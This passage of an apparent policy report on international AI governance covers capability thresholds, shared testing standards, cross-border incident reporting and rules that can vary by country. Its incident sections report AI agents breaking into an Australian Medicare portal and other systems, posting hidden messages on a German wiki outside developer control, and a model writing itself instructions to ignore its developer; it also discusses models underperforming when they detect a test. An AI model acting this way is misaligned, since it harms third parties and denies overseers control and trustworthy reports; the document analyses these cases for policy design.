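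Pretraining loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were about the same. GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of general capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) supports shared measures but lists three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. According to Lorica, Anthropic fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

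Comparing companies is also difficult, since OpenAI measured its models on its own private code. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could game the measure. For example, someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z and so predicts ordinary text badly. They still think a limit on loss would be better than nothing. A researcher at the evaluation group METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, considers loss a much better guide than compute alone, because so much recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently.

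### Thresholds based on what a model can do

The alternative is to base requirements on the results of capability tests. The EU partly does this. The AI Act lets the European Commission consider benchmark results, along with other factors such as the number of business users, when deciding whether a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations has systemic risk. The voluntary White House framework, which officials completed in August 2026, also tests models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Developers also set their own thresholds, which differ between companies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for instance, ties safeguards to levels of ability that OpenAI defines.

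| Trigger | When the developer knows the result | What it misses | How a developer could stay below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training starts | Efficiently trained models | Better training methods |
| Pretraining loss | After the first stage of training | Gains from reinforcement learning | Training that makes the model worse at ordinary text but not at dangerous tasks |
| Capability test | Once the model is nearly finished | Abilities that the testers failed to bring out | Weak testing, or a model that holds back when it detects a test |

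Capability tests measure danger most directly, but by the time a developer has a result, the model already exists and could be stolen or escape. Compute is a poor guide to danger, but a government can know it in advance. The two work better together. A government can use compute to choose which models to test, and the test results to decide what the developer must do next. The compute threshold can then be low, since a harmless model above it would only face an unnecessary test. This fits McCandlish's advice that rules should consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a training run.

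A threshold based on ability still needs an agreed margin for error. If testers can be wrong by 8 points and the dangerous level is 50 percent, a government that waits for a score of 50 will sometimes act too late, while one that acts at 42 will sometimes burden a developer unnecessarily. Countries may reasonably differ on which mistake they would rather risk, but they can make that choice only if the test report states the uncertainty.

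### Who is writing the common standards

The Paris Declaration of November 2026 contains the most specific promise by governments so far. In the text from the Government of the Netherlands, signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardized format and to create a public repository, which could hold test protocols, benchmarking tools and results. The declaration does not set a date or describe the format. It gives the international network a role in making results more comparable, but only four of the network's ten members signed it: Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom.

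OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes an industry effort, the Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped to found and the Linux Foundation hosts. Appia plans to turn international standards into open, practical criteria that outside assessors can check. OpenAI also lists what an evaluation report should disclose: the system tested, its tools and test software, the methods for bringing out its abilities, the resources available, and the checks on the results. The list covers most of the choices in the network's hacking test but omits the scoring rule.

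Some people will worry about OpenAI helping to write criteria for models like its own. In *Position*, Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) argue for technical standards in AI governance but warn that standards can become trade barriers when established companies capture them or small firms can't afford to comply. Open meetings and free reference software would reduce that risk. Governments could also keep the final say over the tests that trigger legal duties.

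The two best-known management standards cannot provide common tests or thresholds for dangerous capabilities. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets out how an organization should manage its AI work, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. The EU is preparing its own standard, prEN 18286, for the quality management systems that the AI Act requires. According to Nannini and colleagues, the draft completed its public enquiry in January 2026. The two standards overlap, but ISO/IEC 42001 starts from the organization's own objectives and lets the organization set its own criteria for acceptable risk. The European standard has to serve the AI Act, which aims to prevent harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

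Once the European Commission has published a reference to a harmonized standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a provider following it meets the corresponding legal requirements. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create this presumption, so a Korean company that has one would still have to show separately that it meets the European rules.

Aligning the two standards more closely would save companies paperwork, but it would not show whether Japanese and Canadian test scores are comparable, because both standards cover a company's processes rather than a model's capabilities. The EU draft also supports the Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, not its rules on frontier models.

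The common methods for assessing dangerous capabilities are still voluntary. The international network completed its first best-practice document in July 2026. In October, Britain's AISI said it wanted to develop best practice that could later inform formal standards, but was not seeking to mandate requirements (*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026).

### A shared test can mean a shared blind spot

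If every country uses the same test, they will all miss the same things, so Romano's objection to common bank rules applies here with little change. The network's exercise contains a small example. The instructions for InterCode's task 79 gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Any laboratory using the same task would have had the same error. A search for phrases such as "timeout" also found signs of trouble with the test environment in 40 percent of model F's failed attempts and 13 percent of model E's. Such faults make models look weaker than they are, which is more dangerous in a safety test than making them look stronger.

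A common test also gives developers a reason to train for it, and they may do so by accident. InterCode's tasks come from picoCTF, a student hacking competition whose solutions are all over the internet, so any model's training data might include them and a high score may reflect memory. Developers could also train a model to refuse or fail the test's tasks while it can still do similar ones. Some models may do this without being trained to, because they may notice that they are being tested. In the fraud tests, agents remarked in a few cases that they seemed to be in a simulation.

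Countries can share a testing protocol while each country's institute writes its own tasks to a common specification and keeps them secret. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology is already moving in this direction with a platform that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

Scores from different secret task sets are not directly comparable, but every institute can run the same reference model on its own set and measure new models against it. Suppose the reference model solves 40 percent of the British tasks and 20 percent of the harder Japanese ones, and a new model solves 60 percent and 35 percent. The new model's raw scores are far apart, but its odds of solving a task are 2.25 times the reference model's in Britain and about 2.15 times in Japan, so the two institutes get similar estimates of how much stronger it is. Examination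 boards use similar methods to compare papers from different years.

Varied tests also give testers more chances to find a dangerous ability. One clear success outweighs several failures, because the failures may only mean that the other testers did not try hard enough. In Hirshleifer's terms, testing is a best-shot good, meaning that the group's result depends on its most successful member. If nine institutes find nothing and the tenth gets a model to break into a well-defended network, the model has the ability, but the other nine benefit from the finding only if the tenth reports its method in enough detail for them to repeat it. Relying on a single success works best for hacking, where it is clear whether a break-in happened. In biology, experts often have to judge whether a model's advice would have helped, so a single alarming result needs a second opinion.

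When test tasks are secret, outsiders cannot find mistakes in them, such as a wrong file name, and a developer whose own servers run the model during a test may still see the questions. Institutes can reduce both problems by letting one another inspect their tasks, running closed models on computers the developer does not control, and publishing each set of tasks after they retire it. Using different questions at each institute also doesn't help if every institute makes the same mistake in the protocol, such as setting too small a budget, or if a model can recognize any test. The common protocol should therefore set a minimum effort and let institutes go beyond it, and at least one institute should be trying something the others have not thought of.

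### Same report, different duties

On this analysis, institutes should all test and report in the same way, down to the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the margin of error. The tasks should vary, and the duty that a result triggers usually can too. Based on the same report, Japan could require a licence, Canada could require a notice and Kenya could require nothing, and each could use the others' laboratories instead of repeating the work. Wasi and colleagues propose a similar division, in which laws set what is acceptable and technical standards set how companies demonstrate it. They would start with standard labels for bias, energy use and data sources. Dangerous capabilities are harder to put on a label, because a detailed public account of how a model helped to design a weapon would itself be dangerous.

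A weakest-link requirement does not work if each country defines it separately. If capable countries agree not to let developers publish the weights of models above a danger level, they have to agree on both the test and the level. If one country allows a model's release because it falls just below that country's threshold, the model becomes available to everyone, including people in countries with stricter thresholds.

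## Reporting incidents across borders

Testers will miss some dangers, and governments then have to learn about them from incidents. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Services Australia found out 12 weeks later from an email.

### From a break-in to a foreign government

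An incident report usually has to pass through five steps before it protects anyone abroad.

| Step | What has to happen | What other countries lose if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The developer, the victim or an outsider notices the event | Other victims stay exposed |
| Classification | Someone decides that the event is serious enough to report | Warning signs that look minor go no further |
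| National notice | The developer tells its own government | Little directly, but that government has nothing to pass on |
| Onward notice | That government tells the other countries affected | Time to protect themselves |
| Response | Authorities repair the weakness and, if necessary, make the developer stop the model | Protection, if only the home country can stop the model |

Several of these steps were slow in the Medicare case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates, from emails and text messages the Australian government tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff opened the email the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September.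 The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026). He had good reason, but even a prompt email to that inbox could have taken nine days to reach his office. A contact point staffed at all hours and known to foreign developers and governments would probably have saved most of that time.

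### Who found the other incidents

Hugging Face was already dealing with the July attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were behind it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference in August to explain how the company found out. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked to have its credentials cancelled and learned that they had already stopped working because of their use in the attack. OpenAI admitted its responsibility in a blog post, which *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) reported on 22 July.

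On 4 September, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents had been using the site as a message board since the spring. The researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. Its leadership had known for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

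More cases followed within days. Shah (2026) reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten other websites for unsanctioned messages, and that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case of its models hacking outside systems during tests. No government was the first to notice the attack on Hugging Face, the wiki case or the Medicare break-in.

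### Four sets of rules

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but sets no fixed deadline. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines. California and New York have their own rules for frontier developers. China has no deadline specific to frontier models, but its general cybersecurity rules cover some of the same events. The rows for California and China show the rules as adopted in 2025.

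| Place | What a company must report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Serious incidents involving its model | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 days for lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control, a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that raises catastrophic risk | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
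| New York | Largely the same events as California | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, from January 2027 |
| China | Cybersecurity incidents above a set level of damage, whether or not AI caused them | For most companies, the provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours for most companies, 1 hour for critical infrastructure |

The first report under the EU code must include the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and any action the company recommends to authorities. The company must then update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

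Suppose a California company is testing an agent in March 2027, using a model it already sells in the EU and New York. The agent breaks into a Brazilian hospital's network and copies files, but nobody is hurt. The company notices on 10 March.

| Place | Must the company report? | Latest date | Who learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach, if it signed the code | 15 March | AI Office |
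| New York | Only if the agent also deceived the company to escape its controls, in a way that raises catastrophic risk | 13 March | State regulator |
| California | Same condition as New York | 25 March | State emergency office |
| China | No, because neither the company nor the hospital is there | None | Nobody |

None of the four regimes requires anyone to tell Brazil. The EU code names no recipient outside the Union, and California's law lets the state pass reports to the federal government but does not mention foreign governments. If the hospital were in China, the hospital itself would have to report the attack, provided the damage was large enough. If the company were Chinese and the hospital Brazilian, the Chinese rules would probably not apply, because they grade incidents mainly by the damage in China.

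Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which covers high-risk systems such as recruitment software, comes closest to requiring authorities to pass incident reports across borders. The provider reports to the authorities of the member state where the incident occurred, and they must immediately notify the European Commission. Under a worldwide version of this rule, a provider would first report an incident in Brazil to the Brazilian authorities.

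The EU and American deadlines start only when the company knows about the incident. If the EU code's five-day limit had applied to the Medicare break-in, OpenAI would have had to report by 17 August, 24 days before it wrote. The limit would not have shortened the 54 days between the break-in and OpenAI's record of it. A reporting rule therefore needs to be paired with a duty to monitor agents, because otherwise a company that monitors less carefully will have less to report.

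### Defining an incident

The German wiki case shows how a list of reportable events can be too narrow. As The Next Web points out, a dormant wiki full of agents' posts involves no clear security breach and no serious harm, so it fits none of the EU code's categories. But other governments would want to know when agents find a way to communicate outside their developer's control.

Health officials faced the same difficulty after SARS, which was not on the list of reportable diseases. In 2005, countries revised the International Health Regulations and replaced the list with four questions for any unusual outbreak. Officials ask whether its impact is serious, whether it is unexpected, whether it could spread internationally and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of the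 assessment. A similar test for AI would have covered the wiki case, because the agents' behaviour was unexpected and had already crossed a border.

Broad questions produce more reports to review. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written by a group led by Chinese and British academics, counts about 400 recorded AI incidents in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024. The figures come from an OECD database built from news stories, so part of the increase reflects press attention. Even so, no government could usefully forward thousands of cases a year. Countries need a shared severity scale so that only the top grades trigger an international alert. Stolen model weights or an AI agent running uncontrolled on the internet should receive a top grade even before anyone is hurt, because it may be too late to respond once the harm is visible.

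Yoshua Bengio, Altman and Amodei each asked the UN Security Council for something like this on 23 September. According to Xinhua, Bengio called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism, and Altman called for accurate and rapid systems for reporting and classifying them. Amodei proposed a notification system for incidents significant to global security. His proposal is the narrowest, which probably makes it the easiest for rival governments to accept, but it might not have covered the wiki.

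### What has to be common

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, identify seven choices in designing a reporting system, including who reports to whom, which incidents count, whether near misses count, how authorities enforce the duty to report and what happens after a report. The framework is meant for one system, but it also helps show which parts several countries would need to share.

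The definition of an incident and the severity scale must be the same everywhere. Otherwise one government could treat as routine what another treats as an emergency, and a missing report could mean either that nothing happened or that the law didn't cover it. A common format lets officials in Nairobi compare a Korean report with a Canadian one. The OECD published a common reporting framework in 2025, and the European Commission says in its draft guidance on high-risk systems that it seeks to align with that framework wherever possible. Each country also needs a contact point that the others know about.

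Penalties can vary, because other countries need the information and have little interest in the fine. Publicity can vary too. Under the EU code, reports go to regulators and not to the public, while another country might prefer to publish a summary of every case. Deadlines for ordinary incidents can also differ, as California's and New York's do, but incidents in the top grade are an exception. If one country gives developers 15 days to report an attack that is still spreading, its neighbours lose that time to respond as well. Countries could agree on a maximum deadline for such cases, perhaps 24 hours after the developer confirms one, and keep their own deadlines for everything else.

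Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in Singapore, said in September that countries don't have to regulate AI in the same way but need common ground on a few practical matters, including incident reporting and communication channels that stay open when competition is intense (Lee (2026), in *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*).

### OpenAI's reporting framework

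On 16 September OpenAI published a voluntary framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour, together with six new cases. According to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams put it on one of three tracks. OpenAI has six business days to disclose a clear case and 12 to disclose one that needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those involving third parties, take longer. An employee who thinks the company should disclose a case can appeal to senior leadership.

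The Medicare break-in would presumably have gone on the slowest track, because it involved a third party. Putting such incidents last makes some sense for public disclosure, since the victim needs time to repair the flaw. Private notice should be fastest in these cases, because a victim cannot start repairing a flaw it has not heard about. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, proposes a law requiring a company to give the victim prompt written notice if its model got past another organization's security without permission and accessed or altered protected systems or confidential information. The proposal covers development and testing, so it would also apply to unreleased models. The victim's government would still have to learn of the incident from the victim.

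OpenAI wants to develop more objective disclosure criteria with other developers and regulators. Until then, it decides for itself which behaviour is worth disclosing, and it judged the wiki case to be similar to others it had already shared.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments published nearly identical sentences about the incident channel they agreed to set up in September, but neither sentence defines an incident. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House promised a channel for "SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese State Council promised one for "AI incidents".

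In November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that the United States and China should each be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving their own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements did not explain who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert. A week later, Abiri's commentary on the Chinese news site Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next round of talks as scheduled for November. Abiri wants the two governments to move on to discussing what developers must do before they release a system.

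A channel between governments is useful only if both sides answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs, and China declined. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Regular exchanges about minor incidents would help build that habit and show each side what the other considers serious. The Paris Declaration includes a commitment on alerts, but neither country has signed it.

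### Secrets and weaknesses

Governments and companies have reasons to hesitate before reporting incidents. An alert about an unrepaired flaw can help attackers find it. A report that an agent escaped from a laboratory gives a rival information about how capable the laboratory's newest model is. After the September summit, Trump said of sharing with China, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (KSL's *China and US agree to establish AI safety channel*).

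These worries apply mostly to technical detail, and a first alert needs very little of it. The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents requires a country to tell other countries that may be affected by a release what happened, when and where, and to give them the information they need to limit the harm. The country does not have to share reactor designs. An alert that an AI agent has been attacking hospital networks could likewise list the systems at risk and describe how to recognize the attack. The victim would receive the full details, and other governments would get them after the repair. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face asked the Security Council to consider mandatory sharing of full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. Traces would be much more useful to investigators, but also to anyone planning to copy the attack, so they are better shared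 only with a closed group of experts.

Companies also fear that a report will be used against them in court. The European Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that it is unclear whether this will hold in practice. Not reporting also carries legal and reputational risks. OpenAI did not disclose the wiki case, and outside researchers then published their own account of it.

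### When one country stays silent

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told no other country. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant found radioactive contamination that had not come from their own reactors, and the Soviet government admitted the accident that evening. Neighbouring countries found out despite the silence, but they lost two days in which they could have protected people.

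Incident reporting for AI should similarly still work partly if one country stops reporting, because reports are not the only source of information. Suppose a developer's government passes on 80 percent of serious incidents, and victims abroad independently identify half of them. Other countries then learn of 90 percent, which is the 80 percent reported plus half of the remaining 20 percent. If that government stops reporting, they still learn of 50 percent, and they still receive reports from every other country. A ban on publishing dangerous weights, by contrast, would fail completely if one country dropped it.

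The loss depends on which country does not report. Kenya has no frontier developer, so other countries would lose little without its reports, but they would lose most of the reports that matter without those from the United States or China. Victims also tend to know less about an incident than developers do. They may see an intrusion without knowing that an AI agent carried it out or which company's agent it was.

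Some incidents have no outside victim. In one of the cases OpenAI disclosed in September, an unreleased model's summaries of its own work included instructions to ignore its developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. No foreign government could have detected this. Other countries learn about events inside a laboratory almost entirely from the developer, its government, or an employee willing to speak.

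## Rules that can differ from country to country

Software that unfairly refuses people loans does harm mainly in the country where the bank lends. Many AI rules address local harms like this. Dennis and colleagues likewise found that countries have less to gain from cooperating on privacy and bias than on most other subjects.

### Duties that follow the user

Suppose a German employer screens job applicants with software from an American company. The EU's AI Act places duties on both companies because the employer uses the software in Germany. If Texas dropped its rules on hiring software, German applicants would be just as protected. The employer also couldn't avoid these duties by sending the applications to a contractor in Singapore, because the Act covers foreign companies whose systems produce output for use in the EU.

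*Platform Responsibility Reforms* (2025), which compares internet platforms with banks, describes the same mechanism in consumer protection. Courts typically apply the law of the consumer's country, not the company's, and a government can tell a foreign platform to follow local content rules or leave. Mutual recognition works poorly for such rules because users would get only the protection offered in the platform's home country.

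The table pairs contrasting rules. Its last column is a judgement about what reaches other countries.

| Subject | One rule | A contrasting rule | What crosses the border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | New York City: a yearly independent bias audit | EU: checks before a company sells the software, from December 2027 | Very little |
| Privacy | Quebec: companies must disclose fully automated decisions and explain them on request | US: no comprehensive federal privacy law | Personal data copied abroad |
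| Sexual images of real people | EU: a ban on AI systems designed to make them without consent | US: platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request | Images and downloadable tools |
| Political content | China: AI services must uphold "core socialist values" | US: the Constitution protects most political speech | Views trained into exported models |
| Liability | EU: from 9 December 2026, makers of defective software pay without proof of fault | US: state law, and courts disagree on whether software is a product | Unpaid judgments against foreign companies |
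| Medical devices | US: a federal agency reviews them | EU: private bodies chosen by governments review most of them | News of faults |
| Cars | US: manufacturers certify their own | EU: a national authority approves each type before sale | News of faults |

Even a city can set such a rule. In New York City, according to Faveri and colleagues, an employer may not use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it picks 50 of 250 men (20 percent) and 30 of 200 women (15 percent), the women's "impact ratio" is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. The employer must publish the ratio, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

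The EU will instead require the software's provider to meet standards for data, documentation and human oversight before selling it, and it treats credit scoring the same way. Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The delay may hurt applicants in Munich but does not affect those in New York. Competition between countries is also weak here, because a company is unlikely to move a job from Munich to Dallas to get cheaper screening software.

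Cars and medical devices are even easier to regulate nationally, because a regulator can stop them before anyone uses them. A poorly tested driverless taxi in Phoenix does not endanger pedestrians in Vienna. The EU has postponed its AI rules for products such as robot-assisted surgical devices to August 2028, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?*. That delay does not make patients in Japan less safe. But if a device turns out to have a fault, patients in every country whose hospitals use it need to know, so countries should share incident reports even though each can approve devices separately.

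### Where local rules leak

Personal data crosses borders easily. European privacy rules work well against companies that want European customers, but they are hard to enforce against companies that only want Europeans' data. Clearview AI, an American company, built a face-recognition database from billions of photographs on the internet, including photographs of Europeans. The Dutch privacy regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024, and Clearview replied that EU law did not apply to it. Europe can keep its own police from using the database, but it cannot easily get the photographs deleted.

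Liability has a similar weak point, because a Dutch court can order a foreign company to pay but may find nothing in the Netherlands to seize. The EU's new product liability rules address this by letting victims claim from the importer or from the maker's representative in the EU. This helps a patient harmed by a faulty AI diagnosis in a Dutch hospital, but not someone harmed by an escaped AI agent that nobody imported.

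Some child protection rules can vary by country. California requires companion chatbots to remind children to take a break every three hours, and a country that set a different interval, or none, would affect only its own children. Rules on tools for making sexual images can also affect people in other countries. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, after users generated sexual images of real people with it. The company restricted the feature, and both countries restored access within weeks.

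That remedy works only for a hosted service. The EU's ban on systems designed to make such images, or images of child sexual abuse, had a grace period that ended on 2 December 2026, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. The ban will not affect a tool that someone has already downloaded, and victims can live in any country. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) reports that China's rules on synthetic media require consent to edit a person's face or voice. Countries can keep their own rules on consent and removal, but a common ban on publishing tools designed to make child sexual abuse images would protect children better than separate national bans.

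### Content rules inside an exported model

A company that runs its own model can apply each country's content rules to that country's users, for instance with a filter for requests from Germany. But if the company trains one country's rules into the model itself, those rules affect users everywhere the model is used.

China's rules on political content are the most discussed example. In September 2025, CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party four times as often as American models. CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China, but independent users had also noticed the models evading questions on subjects such as Taiwan. Since people in many countries download Chinese models, a rule meant for Chinese internet users may shape what students in Nairobi read about Chinese history.

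Other countries have remedies, though. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer the questions it had avoided, and published the result. Downloaded models are easy to retrain, which makes their safeguards useless but also lets users remove political restrictions. Buyers can also choose a different model, as long as several countries produce good ones. The risk grows if one country's developers come to supply nearly everyone, and it mostly affects people who do not know what the developer trained into the model. Requiring developers to publish their models' content rules would help these people, and countries would not have to agree on what the rules should be.

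European rules spread to other countries in the same way. Anthropic explains in *How Claude marks AI-generated content* that it puts an invisible watermark in text from its models to meet commitments under EU law, and that it does this wherever it offers Claude. A lawyer in Brazil who asks Claude for a letter therefore gets the watermark too. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) suggests that Europe could set the default for transparency in this way even where its law does not apply. The watermark is little burden to the lawyer, so few governments are likely to object, although Brazilians had no vote on the rules behind it.

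### Labels on AI-generated content

Each country can decide when readers should see a label on AI-generated content, but a label made in one country is useful in another only if software there can read it. The EU's labelling rules took effect on 2 August 2026. The grace period for marking content from systems already on the market ends on 2 December 2026, according to Usercentrics, a compliance software company. China's rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), have applied since 1 September 2025.

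| | EU | China |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden mark | Required for images, audio, video and text. The EU's voluntary code asks for signed metadata plus a watermark, or a watermark alone for plain text | Required in a file's metadata. Watermarks are encouraged |
| Visible label | Deepfakes, and AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a person reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility | Content that could confuse or mislead the public |
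| Social media platforms | The code encourages them to preserve marks | Must look for marks and add a visible notice |
| Exceptions on request | None in the code for hidden marks | A user may get a copy without a visible label, and the provider must log the request for at least six months |

China and Germany can have different rules for labelling AI-generated pictures without interfering with each other. For example, an AI-generated picture of an imaginary mountain village may carry a hidden mark in its metadata, the information stored in a file alongside its content. If a Chinese platform finds that mark, the picture must carry a visible notice there. A German news site can show the picture without a notice because the village is imaginary, and the EU defines a deepfake as something that resembles a real person, place or event and would falsely appear authentic.

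The two systems' hidden marks are incompatible. China's standards committee has defined its own metadata fields for image files, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted guidelines on identification methods for AI-generated synthetic image content*. Google, Meta and Apple use a different field, according to *China and Spain introduce AI-generated content labelling requirements* by IPTC, the news industry body that maintains that field. C2PA, an open standard for signed records of a file's origin, has adopted the same field. A German checker that looks only for C2PA records would miss a Chinese label, and a Chinese one could miss a European label.

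Western formats are closer to one another. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) finds that the EU's duty points in practice to C2PA and a draft international standard, and that American federal guidance is technically compatible with C2PA. A company could probably write both Chinese and C2PA metadata into one file easily. Agreeing on signatures would be harder, because a signature is useful only if the person checking it trusts whoever issued the signing certificate.

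Watermarks have no common format yet. The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that there are still no standards for making marks work together, except for signed metadata. Each company's watermark generally needs that company's own detector. If a newspaper checks a genuine photograph with 30 detectors, each with an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 percent. The code gives its signatories until 2 February 2027 to adopt a solution, such as building a shared detector or adding a public signpost to the content that shows which detector to use.

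About 190 companies and organisations had signed the code by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission. Anyone who complies in another way has to convince national authorities that the method is good enough. *Transparency as Architecture* (2026) points out that a provider cannot tell from the Act alone what working together across platforms and jurisdictions requires, so a company outside the code has little guidance.

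If one country doesn't require AI tools to mark the pictures they make, labelling becomes less useful in other countries but still helps. Suppose 400 of every 1,000 pictures online are AI-generated. If every AI tool left a mark that survived, any unmarked picture would be human-made. If a quarter of the AI pictures came from tools that leave no mark, 100 of the 700 unmarked pictures, or 14 percent, would be AI-generated, compared with 40 percent of all pictures if there were no labels. A missing label would then no longer prove that a picture was human-made, and it probably never will, because downloadable image generators are in wide use.

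Claude's mark also doesn't prove that Claude wrote a text. Anthropic warns that text can carry the mark because someone used Claude to proofread or translate it. If one country bans AI-written school essays and another bans AI-written court filings, both should treat the mark as a reason to ask how the text was written.

A shared metadata format needs limits on what it records. China requires metadata to include the provider's name or code and a number for each item, which could help the authorities trace a picture. The EU code asks companies to keep privacy-sensitive information out of the metadata they add. Countries could agree on a few fields that show that a file is AI-generated and which company's tool made it, and leave out anything that might identify the user.

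### What countries gain by differing

Countries sometimes agree on a text but want different things. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of fairness, a principle that every G20 member supports. It contrasts European bans on facial recognition with China, which, in the name of social stability, permits technology that recognizes ethnicity. The EU's final AI Act bans only some uses of facial recognition, but it forbids systems that infer a person's race from their face. A single rule acceptable to both the EU and China would have to be vague enough to allow both approaches.

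Separate rules also limit the harm from a mistake. Suppose ten countries each write a rule for hiring software, and each rule has a 20 percent chance of being badly wrong. On average, two countries will get it wrong, and those two can copy the other eight. If all ten adopt one rule, there is a 20 percent chance that it fails everywhere, with no better example to copy. The average initial harm is the same either way, so the advantage comes from learning. It disappears if nobody measures the results, or if the rule is a weakest-link requirement, where two bad rules out of ten are enough to harm everyone.

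Soon after New York City began enforcing its audit law in 2023, researchers checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so a missing audit could mean either that the employer uses no such tool or that it ignored the law. Other cities can learn from this and define more clearly which software their own laws cover.

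The laws on frontier models in California, New York and Illinois look like a second experiment. Lehane argues that they are converging on a common baseline of published safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. Lehane says California established the framework, New York showed that another state could adopt it, and Illinois added the audits. OpenAI, which warns states against "policy creep" beyond these elements, has an interest in this reading because it wants a single national standard and would have to comply with any extra requirements.

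The convergence is partly real, since New York rewrote its law to match California's definitions. But when states copy one another, their agreement is weak evidence that the rule is right. The laws also make a poor experiment, because the same few companies must obey all of them. If serious incidents fall after Illinois introduces audits, they will fall in California as well, and nobody will be able to compare an audited developer with an unaudited one. The strictest state can determine what companies do in every state, as the deadlines for incident reports suggest. Hiring laws make better experiments because most employers operate in only one place.

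Lehane still wants states to act as "laboratories of democracy" on protecting young people, AI education, electricity and the environment. This roughly matches the distinction between local and shared harms, though it also leaves OpenAI's main product under one federal rule.

### What fragmentation costs

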